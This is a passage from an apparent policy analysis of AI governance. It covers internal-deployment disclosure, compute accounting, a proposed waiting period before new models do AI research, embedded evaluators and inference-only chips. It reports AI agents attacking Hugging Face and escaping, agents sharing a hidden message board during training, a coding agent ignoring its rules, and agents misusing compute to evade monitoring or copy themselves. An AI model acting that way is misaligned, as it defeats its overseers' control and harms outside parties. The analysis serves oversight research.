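Finally, officials can't request information about a model they don't know exists. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that two senators introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and weights. But the department would have to know which company to ask, and the bill would forbid only the release of a non-compliant model outside the company. New York's register will list companies, but not the models they run internally.

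Kwon and Casper suggest basing the rules either on what a model is used for, such as work the company depends on, or on a number, such as the total compute spent running it. A number would be easier to check but might track risk poorly. For example, a duty could begin once a developer's own staff and agents had generated a trillion tokens with a model. The 10,000 agents in the earlier example would reach that in a little over three weeks. The threshold would apply equally to a billing assistant and an AI researcher, and officials would need a compute account to enforce it.

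### What developers could disclose

The American laws largely let developers decide what to include in the internal-use summary. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions for developers to answer in it. They count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. This definition suits automated research better than one limited to unreleased models, because a company's research agents may run on a model it also sells.

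| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose | Main benefit | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research, differences from public models, share of internal inference that goes to these models | Outsiders can see how fast internal models are improving | Reveals strategy and may make rivals speed up |
| Usage | Tasks, how long agents work without human direction, share of changes to training code that an expert reviews | Shows how far a mistake or sabotage could spread | Reveals how the company works and could attract criticism |
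| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Outside experts can find weaknesses | Could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, avoid the safeguards |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, responses to incidents | Shows who controls powerful models | Companies may avoid investigating problems they would have to disclose |

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the objections by publishing short summaries and giving the details to regulators or outside evaluators in confidence. Their case is strongest on safeguards, where outside scrutiny has already found faults. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own staff had not reported them, so a summary by the company would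 have left them out.

Competition is a more serious objection. If a company discloses that it has moved a large share of its compute to internal research, its rivals may become alarmed and do the same, although the same information might reassure them under an agreement. Confidential reporting avoids this risk, but also means that rivals can't use the report as a reason to slow down.

Charnock and colleagues pick four questions for developers to answer first, because the full list would be a burden. They cover which behaviours a developer monitors and how it would respond, how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The last question bears directly on automated research. The question about the share of internal inference is not among the four, so a developer could answer all of them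 without disclosing how much compute its research agents use.

They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's use of internal models changes significantly. They acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to confirm a report's contents, but argue that developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could embarrass them later. This argument is plausible while the reports have no consequences, but less plausible under a pacing rule.

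### Agents that misuse their developer's chips

An honest report can still be wrong, because the developer may not know everything its agents are doing. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), whose recommendations grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 experts, recommends that developers build tools to detect their own agents "egregiously misusing compute", for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

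Clymer and colleagues describe agents taking chips intended for experiments and using them to study how to evade monitoring or copy themselves to other machines. An agent could also tamper with the developer's servers so that staff no longer knew what code was running. The researchers' proposed defences include monitoring agents' actions, limiting the compute available for each experiment, and restricting or shutting down agents that behave suspiciously. The researchers want these defences to work even against a model trying to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the model is trustworthy.

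They want the tools in place by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. A laboratory reaches that point when it would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. The threshold is not binding, and they describe it as a way of communicating, not a trigger for action. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 makes the recommendation look less hypothetical than it did in 2025.

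The same tools would make a compute account more reliable. If an agent runs a forbidden experiment under the name of an approved one, the totals will still add up, and the developer will report the false entry in good faith. But the tools would probably miss small experiments, since the recommendation concerns large amounts of compute.

### Turning reports into evidence

A California summary includes only what the developer chose to assess and report. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, however, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check its framework, its summaries of risk from internal use and its compliance with the ban on misleading statements. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the company published.

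To protect the auditor's independence, the law bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year. It can also require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the state is also entitled only to a redacted copy.

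The auditor checks a company largely against its own framework. If the framework does not mention research compute, the auditor has no clear reason to count chips. None of the three state laws requires a developer to report how much compute it uses for research. An annual audit could establish that a company ran the risk assessments it described, but not that its research stayed below some level of compute. To verify such a limit, the law would have to require developers to account for their compute and let the auditor, or embedded evaluators, check that account.

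California and Illinois can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that voluntarily included a cap on automated research in its framework would be legally bound by it. The company could later remove the cap, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. These laws may discourage companies from making precise promises, because a vague framework is harder to break.

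Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception is fair to developers who make honest mistakes, but it also gives some protection to developers that never looked closely. A rule that specified what developers must measure would make it harder for them to stay ignorant when it suits them.

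The fines are small. At $2 per chip-hour, running 10,000 unexplained H100s costs $480,000 a day, so California's maximum penalty for a violation would cover about two days of that use. Kwon and Casper suggest fines that scale with revenue, as the EU's already do, or personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. They also suggest barring a company from releasing models until it complies, which would probably hurt the company more than a fine but would not stop internal research.

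A company can be penalized for a false report only if someone discovers it, and that person will often be an employee. California forbids retaliation against staff who warn of a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or report a violation of the law. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who noticed an odd training job would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois protects any employee who reports a violation in good faith. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law. Neither California nor Illinois pays informants.

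These protections help most when employees know what their company reported. An engineer who never sees the confidential summary can't tell that it left out a project. Officials could ask developers to show each summary to the staff whose work it describes, though this would increase the risk of leaks.

Even a well-audited report informs only the government that receives it. California's law lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, but that clause does not mention the internal-use summaries. Foreign governments have no right to see those summaries. If the United States and China agreed to slow research, each would need evidence it could examine itself, and confidential summaries sent to a California agency would not provide it.

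### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026), each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord covers companies in every state, and its auditors could in principle examine things the state laws omit, such as research compute.

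The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court (NDTV Profit, *"Robust Internal Control"*, 2026). A company that dismissed its auditor or narrowed the audit would face criticism but no fine under the accord. The company might still break California law if it misled the public about how it managed catastrophic risk. Illinois will accept a federal standard in place of its own only if that standard requires equivalent independent audits, so a voluntary promise is unlikely to replace the state audits due to begin in 2028.

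## A waiting period before new models may do AI research

Under the state laws, a developer can finish training a model, write up its risks and start using it to build its successor, all on the same day. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a federal law requiring a wait before a new model may help build later ones, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic announced its own, shorter wait at the same time.

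### Fourteen days, or sixty to ninety

The essay builds on Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had become better at building their successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggested what a more capable swarm might do. Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states as far as possible.

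By November he had five principles for a law, and *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay (Parekh, 2026), lists them. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they started training it or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers would wait before using new models for AI research, and they could not proceed with models above set levels of ability without matching gains in safety.

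Under its own rule, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at developing later models during the first 14 days after training it, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that work on alignment (making models behave as intended), security and safety is exempt. The proposed law would be stricter, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the law's waiting period.

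| | Anthropic's own rule | Proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Who waits | Anthropic | Companies at or near the frontier |
| Which models | Each model that advances the frontier | Significantly more capable frontier models |
| How long | 14 days after training | 60 to 90 days |
| Who can lengthen it | Anthropic | A qualified agency |
| Status | An experiment, announced November 30 | An outline, with no bill text or sponsor |

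### A limit on use

The waiting period limits internal deployment, not training. While it lasts, the developer can test the new model, use it for safety work and even start training a successor without the new model's help. Older models can keep doing research. The chips may be just as busy as before, so a verifier could use chip snapshots to confirm that a training run was postponed but would learn little from them about whether the developer is observing the waiting period.

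The cost to the developer depends on how much better the new model is at research. If research moves *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *w* days sets the developer back by:

delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays research by about 5 days and a 90-day wait by 30. If it would make research ten times as fast, the delays rise to about 13 and 81 days. The rule therefore has little effect today but would have a large one if automation made research much faster, which fits Amodei's comparison of it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The rule also limits how often a developer can use one model to help build the next. If every model needed its predecessor's help, a developer could build at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, but only four to six with the legal waiting period. These delay estimates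 are somewhat high, because staff can plan work for the new model while they wait.

The waiting period is also meant to let people study a model before it helps build the next one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei thinks even a limited delay will stop a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and Anthropic may lengthen the delay. Fourteen days is short for serious study. METR's staff needed eleven weeks to judge how fast Anthropic's research was moving, which would fit into 90 days but not 14.

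### When a model is new

The waiting period starts when training ends, but developers save copies of a model throughout training, and a copy from a month before the end may already be a better researcher than the previous model. If the rule covers only the finished model, staff could use unfinished copies for AI research without waiting. A developer that updates its model every week may never finish training, in which case the waiting period would never start.

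A clearer rule would give each saved copy its own date and let research agents use only copies that are old enough. With weekly updates, a 14-day wait would keep the agents two updates behind the newest version, and a 90-day wait would keep them 13 behind. The developer could give an outsider a hash of each copy on the day it was saved. To settle a dispute about a copy's age, an inspector could compare the hash of the weights an agent had loaded with that dated list. Repairs to a faulty model would also have to wait, so an evaluator would need the power to exempt urgent ones.

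### Which models advance the frontier

"The frontier" could mean the best model the developer has built or the best model anyone has built. In the second case, a developer would have to compare its model with rivals' unreleased ones, which it can't see. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to a pause.

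Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that what an AI system can do increasingly depends on the software around the model and the compute used to run it. A model that scores no better by itself might therefore do much better research inside improved agent software. They also expect rules triggered by a model's characteristics to go out of date quickly, and would regulate large developers instead. Amodei's outline moves partway toward that approach by covering only companies near the frontier, but it still needs a test for each model. If the test is whether a model is "significantly more capable", a developer could also advance through a series of small improvements without ever triggering the waiting period.

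Parekh writes that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new metric based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, but it may not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which can make a model a better agent without making it better at predicting text.

A safer rule would make every new model from a covered company wait by default. To end the wait early, the developer would have to show that the model is no better at research than its predecessor. An outside tester would run both models on the same tasks, in the agent software that the developer's staff actually use. The developer would have a reason to cooperate, since any delay in testing would prolong the wait.

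### What counts as research on later models

A new model that rewrites the training program for the next model is clearly doing forbidden work. It could also help by writing training data, grading another model's attempts in reinforcement learning, or answering a researcher's question about an experiment. If the test is what the work was "aimed at", every dispute becomes an argument about intentions. An easier test would be whether anything the new model wrote reached the code, data or plans for a later model.

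Under a waiting period, the verifier has to check which model did a job. This is easier than working out what the job was for, as a ban on research would require. The verifier could use exact replay on a random sample of research agents' records from the 14 days. If the older weights reproduce an agent's recorded output, the older model wrote it. The developer would also need to keep a list of every server that loaded the new weights and every account that used them. Anthropic already keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters, according to Parekh, so the list could be short.

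Releasing a model to customers would open another way around the waiting period. If Anthropic sold a model on its first day, a rival could use it for AI research while Anthropic's own staff could not. The Straits Times describes the proposed law as setting a period in which a frontier model cannot be used to enhance future ones. That might cover the rival too, but the verifier would then have to watch customers as well as the developer.

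### The exemption for safety work

Safety researchers have to run the new model to study it, but the same experiment may help with both safety and developing later models. IFP's pacing rule has the same problem. TechTrenches objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety, although Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge this.

The developer could register each safety project before the new model starts on it, naming the staff involved and their research question. It could then keep the project's code and data separate until the wait ends. If an evaluator decided that a project had really been research on later models, the developer could be made to hold back the results for longer. Researchers would still remember the ideas, so this would reduce the benefit of cheating without removing it.

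Any such dispute needs a quick answer, because a court would not rule before a 14-day wait ended. An evaluator could decide immediately, subject to appeal, with the model kept off the disputed work in the meantime. The longer legal period would give a government agency time to hear the appeal before the wait ended.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In his September essay, Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable. The Indian Express reports that they would have desks, access badges, company laptops and mostly the same permissions as the company's risk-assessment teams. They would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess both training methods and finished models. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that they could publish their findings independently,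 subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions.

People with that access could check most of the records described above. Suppose the new model does 100,000 jobs during its 14 days, all labelled as testing or safety work, but 1 percent of them are research on later models. Evaluators who examined 300 jobs at random would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one mislabelled job. Six people could do that in ten working days by checking five jobs each per day. If only 0.1 percent were mislabelled, then to have the same chance they would need to check 3,000 jobs, or 50 each per day, and would have to rely on software for most of the reading.

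Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Amodei writes that the White House accord called for similar steps across the industry, though an outside auditor who visits a lab sees much less than an evaluator who works there every day.

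Evaluators have received less access than was promised. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the companies with letting evaluators in but says they have stopped short of full employee-like access, because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to protect. TechTrenches points out that Amodei does not say whether anyone checks compliance with the 14-day wait, logs which jobs used the new model or publishes the log. So nobody has publicly given the evaluators the task of checking the waiting period.

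The evaluators may also lack independence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it, and asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that if Anthropic's investors pay them as much as the company's own staff earn, they depend on the company, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company whose fraud the firm failed to stop.

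A draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October deals with part of this. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and a laboratory could pay them only if the payment did not depend on their findings. They would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of completing an assessment, and the company could not cancel that duty. The duty would not answer Karpf's point about careers, which a levy on all covered companies and a ban on evaluators moving straight to a laboratory might address better.

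### Incidents that the developer discovers late

Logs and evaluators help only if the developer's records include what its agents did. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the attack took place from July 11 to 13, 2026, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on July 16. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI's models had also shared what amounted to a message board during months of training, and OpenAI detected this only after the attack.

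A delay of a week is half of Anthropic's waiting period, and a delay of several months could last longer than the proposed legal one. A developer could therefore certify in good faith that a new model had done no research on its successors, and later learn that it had. For example, while doing a permitted safety task, the new model might leave a suggestion where agents running on an older model would find it. Evaluators reading the developer's logs would not see any activity that the logs failed to record.

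A written instruction is weak protection against agents using a new model during the waiting period. The programmer behind TechTrenches runs coding agents under a file of rules, and one of them ignored a rule written in capitals and published code twice. Keeping the new weights off research servers is stronger protection, because an agent can't call a model it can't reach. A sound rule would also require the developer to keep its logs long enough to search them again, correct any certificate that turns out to be false, and accept a longer wait for its next model. If only deliberate breaches counted, a developer would have little reason to look closely.

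### Objections at home

Critics object that Anthropic wrote the rule, applies it and judges its own compliance. Its record gives this criticism some support. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi observes that the company can change its main safety policy at any time, so outsiders have to rely on trust. Amodei agrees in principle that letting big technology firms regulate themselves is not "a complete solution", and says this is why a law is needed. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that a single company abandoning its voluntary promises could put the public at risk.

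However, Anthropic's October draft bill would give the government much less power than Amodei's essay proposes. Only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft bars all other officials from suspending a model's development or internal use. Letting an agency extend a waiting period on its own would conflict with that approach. The November essay may mark a change of position, and the way to tell will be whether Anthropic supports a bill that includes the waiting period.

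Other critics think such a rule favors the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules aimed at laboratories that can afford large legal teams end up being written by those laboratories, which then shut others out. In The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a few companies setting limits under an antitrust exemption. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic's June call to slow down came days after it reportedly filed for a stock-market listing.

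This criticism applies poorly to the waiting period itself, which most burdens the company whose new model is furthest ahead of its old one and doesn't burden a start-up far from the frontier. It applies better to the rest of the package, since a company approaching the frontier would have to pay for the same tests and evaluators with much less money.

Le Pogam also thinks the regulator would be a single point of failure, because Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. A fixed wait that applies to everyone gives officials little discretion, which is an advantage over the power to block training. But if an agency could extend the wait any number of times, it could turn a 90-day wait into an indefinite ban on one company's model. Capping extensions, publishing the reasons for them and allowing appeals would reduce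 that risk, but would also make it harder to respond to a model that was still dangerous after 90 days.

Representative Greg Casar, by contrast, calls slowing down insufficient. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. They are right that the waiting period doesn't limit how powerful AI can become, since a developer that waited 90 days with each new model could still reach superintelligence, only later. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would still oppose a pause that every country joined.

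A voluntary wait gives rivals time to catch up. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. With American rivals so close behind, Anthropic can probably stay ahead if it loses up to 14 days per generation, but not if it waits 90 days alone. A law requiring the wait would remove that problem within the United States. The next Congress will have a Democratic majority, but Punto Informatico notes that Donald Trump could veto the law.

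### Whether the rule could work between states

Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. The next would set up shared tests before release, the third would set a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, and the hardest would be a full slowdown or pause. He compares the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side its deterrent, and argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

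The comparison is weaker for verification. Inspectors could count missiles whenever they visited, but a waiting period forbids only one use of a model for a few weeks, and the owner can copy the model. In an agreement between states, the verifier would have to establish when the new model was finished, that research agents at declared sites ran on older models, and that no copy of the new one was doing AI research elsewhere.

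The first is feasible for a model that comes out of a large declared training run, but less so for one that improves through many small updates. Replay in a facility that both sides accept could address the second, if the developer's records were complete. For the third, inspectors would have to control every connection to the building from the moment training ended, because a state that had already copied the weights to a hidden cluster could use them throughout the wait. Even with perfect control, a new training method is short enough for someone to memorize and take out of the building.

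Embedded evaluators would help, but each government would have to let its rival's nationals, or staff of a body both trusted, work inside its leading laboratories, and neither has offered to. The two could probably verify, at most, a mutual waiting period at declared sites. That would mainly reassure a state that already had good intelligence on the other's hidden sites.

China also has less reason to accept the limit than the missile comparison implies. Amodei wants the United States to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off China's remote access to data centres, and act against unauthorised distillation of American models. He thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate. For Beijing, agreeing to a speed limit on those terms could lock in its disadvantage.

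The American lead could also shrink if only American companies waited. Freedom Bunker gives Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each new model doubled the pace of research, a 90-day wait would set American companies back 45 days per generation, or six months over four generations. That is a serious loss, though it would be smaller if Chinese developers also had fewer chips. thezvi considers the American lead large enough for reasonable precautions.

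The first Chinese reactions were hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the newspaper *Global Times* accusing Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". He also says Xi Jinping called the September essay a "Cold War playbook". A newspaper's editorial line is weak evidence of what a government would sign, and Beijing agreed to talks within two weeks of the essay.

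After Trump met Xi, the United States announced on September 25 a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A day later, the Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the channel and the encouragement of further cooperation. But the channel could pass on only incidents that a company had noticed, and neither government has accepted a limit on the pace of research. Trump would have to impose a waiting period at home before he could credibly ask Xi for one, and CNA reported in October that he had dismissed the calls to slow down as "negative forces".

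## Chips that run models but cannot train them

To check a waiting period, a verifier has to know which model did each job at every site throughout the period. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions think a change to the chips could remove most of that work. In early October 2026 they published a working paper on a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, during which factories would make only chips that can run AI models but are impractical for training new ones. Two of them, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in an interview with the science magazine Nautilus. They also summarised it with the Berkeley economist Eichengreen in a Mint op-ed, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (2026).

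Under the plan, factories would stop making the training-capable chips used in today's large data centres and make inference-only chips instead. As the new chips became plentiful, governments would phase out the old ones. A few internationally governed "scientific preserves" could keep training-capable chips for declared research. The researchers assume that the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can confirm the other is pausing.

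### What the chip would have to prevent

Holliday told Nautilus that training needs certain operations that the chip would restrict, but he did not name them. Choosing them is harder than it sounds. In one layer of a model, the chip multiplies the incoming numbers x by the layer's weights W:

y = W·x

In training, the chip then runs the backward pass to find g, which measures how the error changes with each layer's output, and adjusts the weights:

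new W = W − η·g·xᵀ

Here η is a small step size and xᵀ is x written as a row. These are multiplications and additions, which an inference chip also needs, so a designer cannot prevent training by leaving out its arithmetic. But training also has to keep each layer's x in memory until the backward pass reaches it, write new weights, and exchange updates between chips. A designer could try to limit any of these.

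| Restriction | Effect on training | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Little arithmetic, much memory | A run needs many more chips | Only raises the cost, and reading long prompts needs arithmetic too |
| Slow links between chips | Chips cannot combine their updates quickly | Fast inference uses the same links |
| Fixed order of operations | Programmers cannot run the backward pass | Workarounds, and new model designs may not run |
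| Weights that the owner cannot change | Training has nothing to adjust | Owners cannot repair or adapt the model |

The first restriction fits what customers want. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that a standard AI chip uses less than 10% of its arithmetic capacity while a model writes its answer. A chip with a twentieth of that capacity might therefore write answers almost as fast. A training run that now takes 100,000 standard chips would need two million of these chips, but a country that relied on AI services for ten years might own that many.

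Limiting the links between chips conflicts with commercial demand. In *How to win the largest market in AI*, the investment firm a16z describes a commercial inference chip whose fast links pool memory, so that a whole rack works as one machine while the model generates output. The limit would have to allow fast links within a rack and block them between racks, but engineers have already found ways to train models across slow connections.

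Blocking the backward pass would not be enough by itself either, because some training methods use only operations that inference needs. They make small random changes to the weights, run the model normally and keep the changes that improve its score. These methods are usually much less efficient for large models. A chip whose weights the owner can't change would prevent this kind of training as well.

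### Enforcing approved models

Holliday says the chips could be set up to run only models that have passed safety standards. One way to do this is for a regulator to digitally sign the hash of an approved model's weights, and for the chip to load weights only if the signature is valid. The regulator can approve a corrected model later without anyone replacing the hardware. But the owner has physical possession of the chip for years and can keep trying to defeat the check, and anyone who steals the signing key can approve any model.

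The op-ed describes a more rigid version, in which the manufacturer builds an approved model's architecture and weights into the circuits, so an owner can't load a different model. According to Eichengreen and colleagues, such chips already exist but are not very attractive to buyers, because a better model soon makes them obsolete. A pause would remove that drawback. However, if researchers later found a dangerous flaw in the model, operators could only filter its inputs and outputs or scrap the chips. A manufacturer could leave some writable memory for corrections, but an owner could then train whatever was stored there.

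Companies already sell specialised inference chips that can handle real workloads. Kleiner Perkins, an investor in the chip start-up Etched, reports that Etched's system runs production work. But chips that are good at inference may also be usable for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that buyers could probably repurpose some current inference chips for training fairly easily, and cites a demonstration on Amazon's Inferentia. It suggests that other chips may already be unsuitable for training because they perform operations in an inflexible order. It rates the feasibility of a chip purpose-built to run models but not train them as medium, with one to four years of work. Fithian and Holliday describe a design goal rather than a chip that has withstood opponents' attempts to train models on it.

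### One inspection at the factory

Chips that cannot train models appeal to verifiers because a chip's physical limits are the same whoever uses it. Inspectors could examine the design, watch production and compare a sample of finished chips with the approved version. They would not need to decide whether an agent was working for a bank or an AI laboratory, so they would avoid the false alarms that come with judging jobs from sensor readings. The developer would not have to show inspectors its code or its customers' data, but the manufacturer would have to show them its designs.

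Few factories could make a forbidden chip. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Shipping a single machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Fithian says China, which has probably come closest to building the whole supply chain at home, can make the second-best type of printing machine but still needs foreign components.

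Eichengreen and colleagues concede that governments would have to monitor chip production strictly, which means checking each new design and the output of every plant for as long as the pause lasts. Inspectors would also have to rule out a hidden training mode in a chip with billions of transistors. The United States and Russia never agreed on a processor that both trusted for arms-control inspections, and an AI chip is far more complicated. Chips wired for one model might be easier to check because an inspector could look for weights that can be changed.

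### The chips already in use

The factory check does not cover the roughly 20 million frontier chips that already exist. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, a run that an owner could hardly disguise as some other use. He adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Governments would still have to find and register the vast majority of the chips, and he expects purchase and tax records to help, since a business that spends $10 million on computers will report it to claim the tax deduction.

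This argument works well for American companies but poorly for a secret state project, which files no tax returns. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* mentions reports that Chinese companies have acquired controlled chips illicitly. Any records of a smuggled chip will name the wrong owner.

A shortage of chips also hinders frontier training more than it hinders research. The table shows what a small remnant of the old chip stock could do if each chip matched an H100 and ran at 30 percent of full speed.

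| Share of 20 million chips left over | Chips | Time for a 10²⁶ FLOP run | Time to repeat the experiments behind Barnett's 36 innovations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 19 days | 7 hours |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 6 months | 3 days |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 5 years | 1 month |

A census that found 99.9 percent of the chips would be an extraordinary success, but the chips it missed would still be enough for a large research programme if one owner held them all. They would more likely be scattered among many owners, and without replacements their number would shrink over ten years as they broke down.

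Until the new chips arrived, inspectors would need other ways to stop the old ones from training models. Fithian says that researchers are still developing the tools for this and will probably need some time to make them reliable. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, a post that is not about the Berkeley plan, Lui (2026) supports this work but warns against devoting most technical and political effort to it. The alternative is to verify that training stays within agreed limits, which is harder but lets some training continue.

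*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, describes a blunter rule. Companies would have to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers until better measures were ready. This would also stop a developer from running its own research agents, which inference-only chips would still allow. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests that if nobody trusted the monitoring, states could disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. They would then lose the income from inference that makes a hardwired pause affordable.

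### Automated research without training

Holliday told Nautilus that the chips would prevent people or earlier models from training new models, so AI systems could not improve themselves that way. This is correct, but training is only one part of AI research. On inference-only chips, agents could still read papers, prove theorems, write training code, design chips, plan experiments and generate training data for use after the pause.

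Agents could also complete one kind of research cycle without any training. They could rewrite the software that divides a task among many copies of a model, test the new version on a benchmark, and keep it if the score improves. The pause would not prevent these gains, though nobody knows how far they would go with the weights fixed for ten years.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats restricting inference and restricting training as separate capacities, and adds that measures aimed at training matter less once developers have trained dangerous systems. The timing of a pause is therefore important. If it began after developers had models able to do most research work, it would leave millions of copies of those models running on permitted chips.

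What the agents would lack is experiments. Whitfill and Wu's formula for research effort, with equal weights on compute and labour, gives a rough idea of how much that matters. Suppose that the pause removes 99 percent of the compute available for training experiments while inference-only chips multiply research labour by a thousand. Suppose also that training methods had been improving threefold a year and that the logarithm of the yearly gain rises and falls with research effort. The op-ed says that going significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips, so take 500,000. The time until 10,000 chips could do the same job, which is roughly where Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to start missing sites, is:

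years = ln(500,000 / 10,000) / (F × ln 3)

F is research effort relative to its level before the pause.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort F | Yearly gain in training efficiency | Years until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause, both inputs unchanged | 1 | 3 times | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.02 times | about 180 |
| 0.83 | 0.19 | 1.2 times | 19 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 times | 1.1 |

The pause lasts ten years only if σ is below about 0.87. Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, so on these assumptions the same plan could hold for nearly two decades or fail in little more than a year. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because agents would find it hard to tell which of their untested ideas work in large models. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient, and that cheating may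 become easier to hide as it does. This is why Scher wants a durable halt to cover algorithms and data as well as compute.

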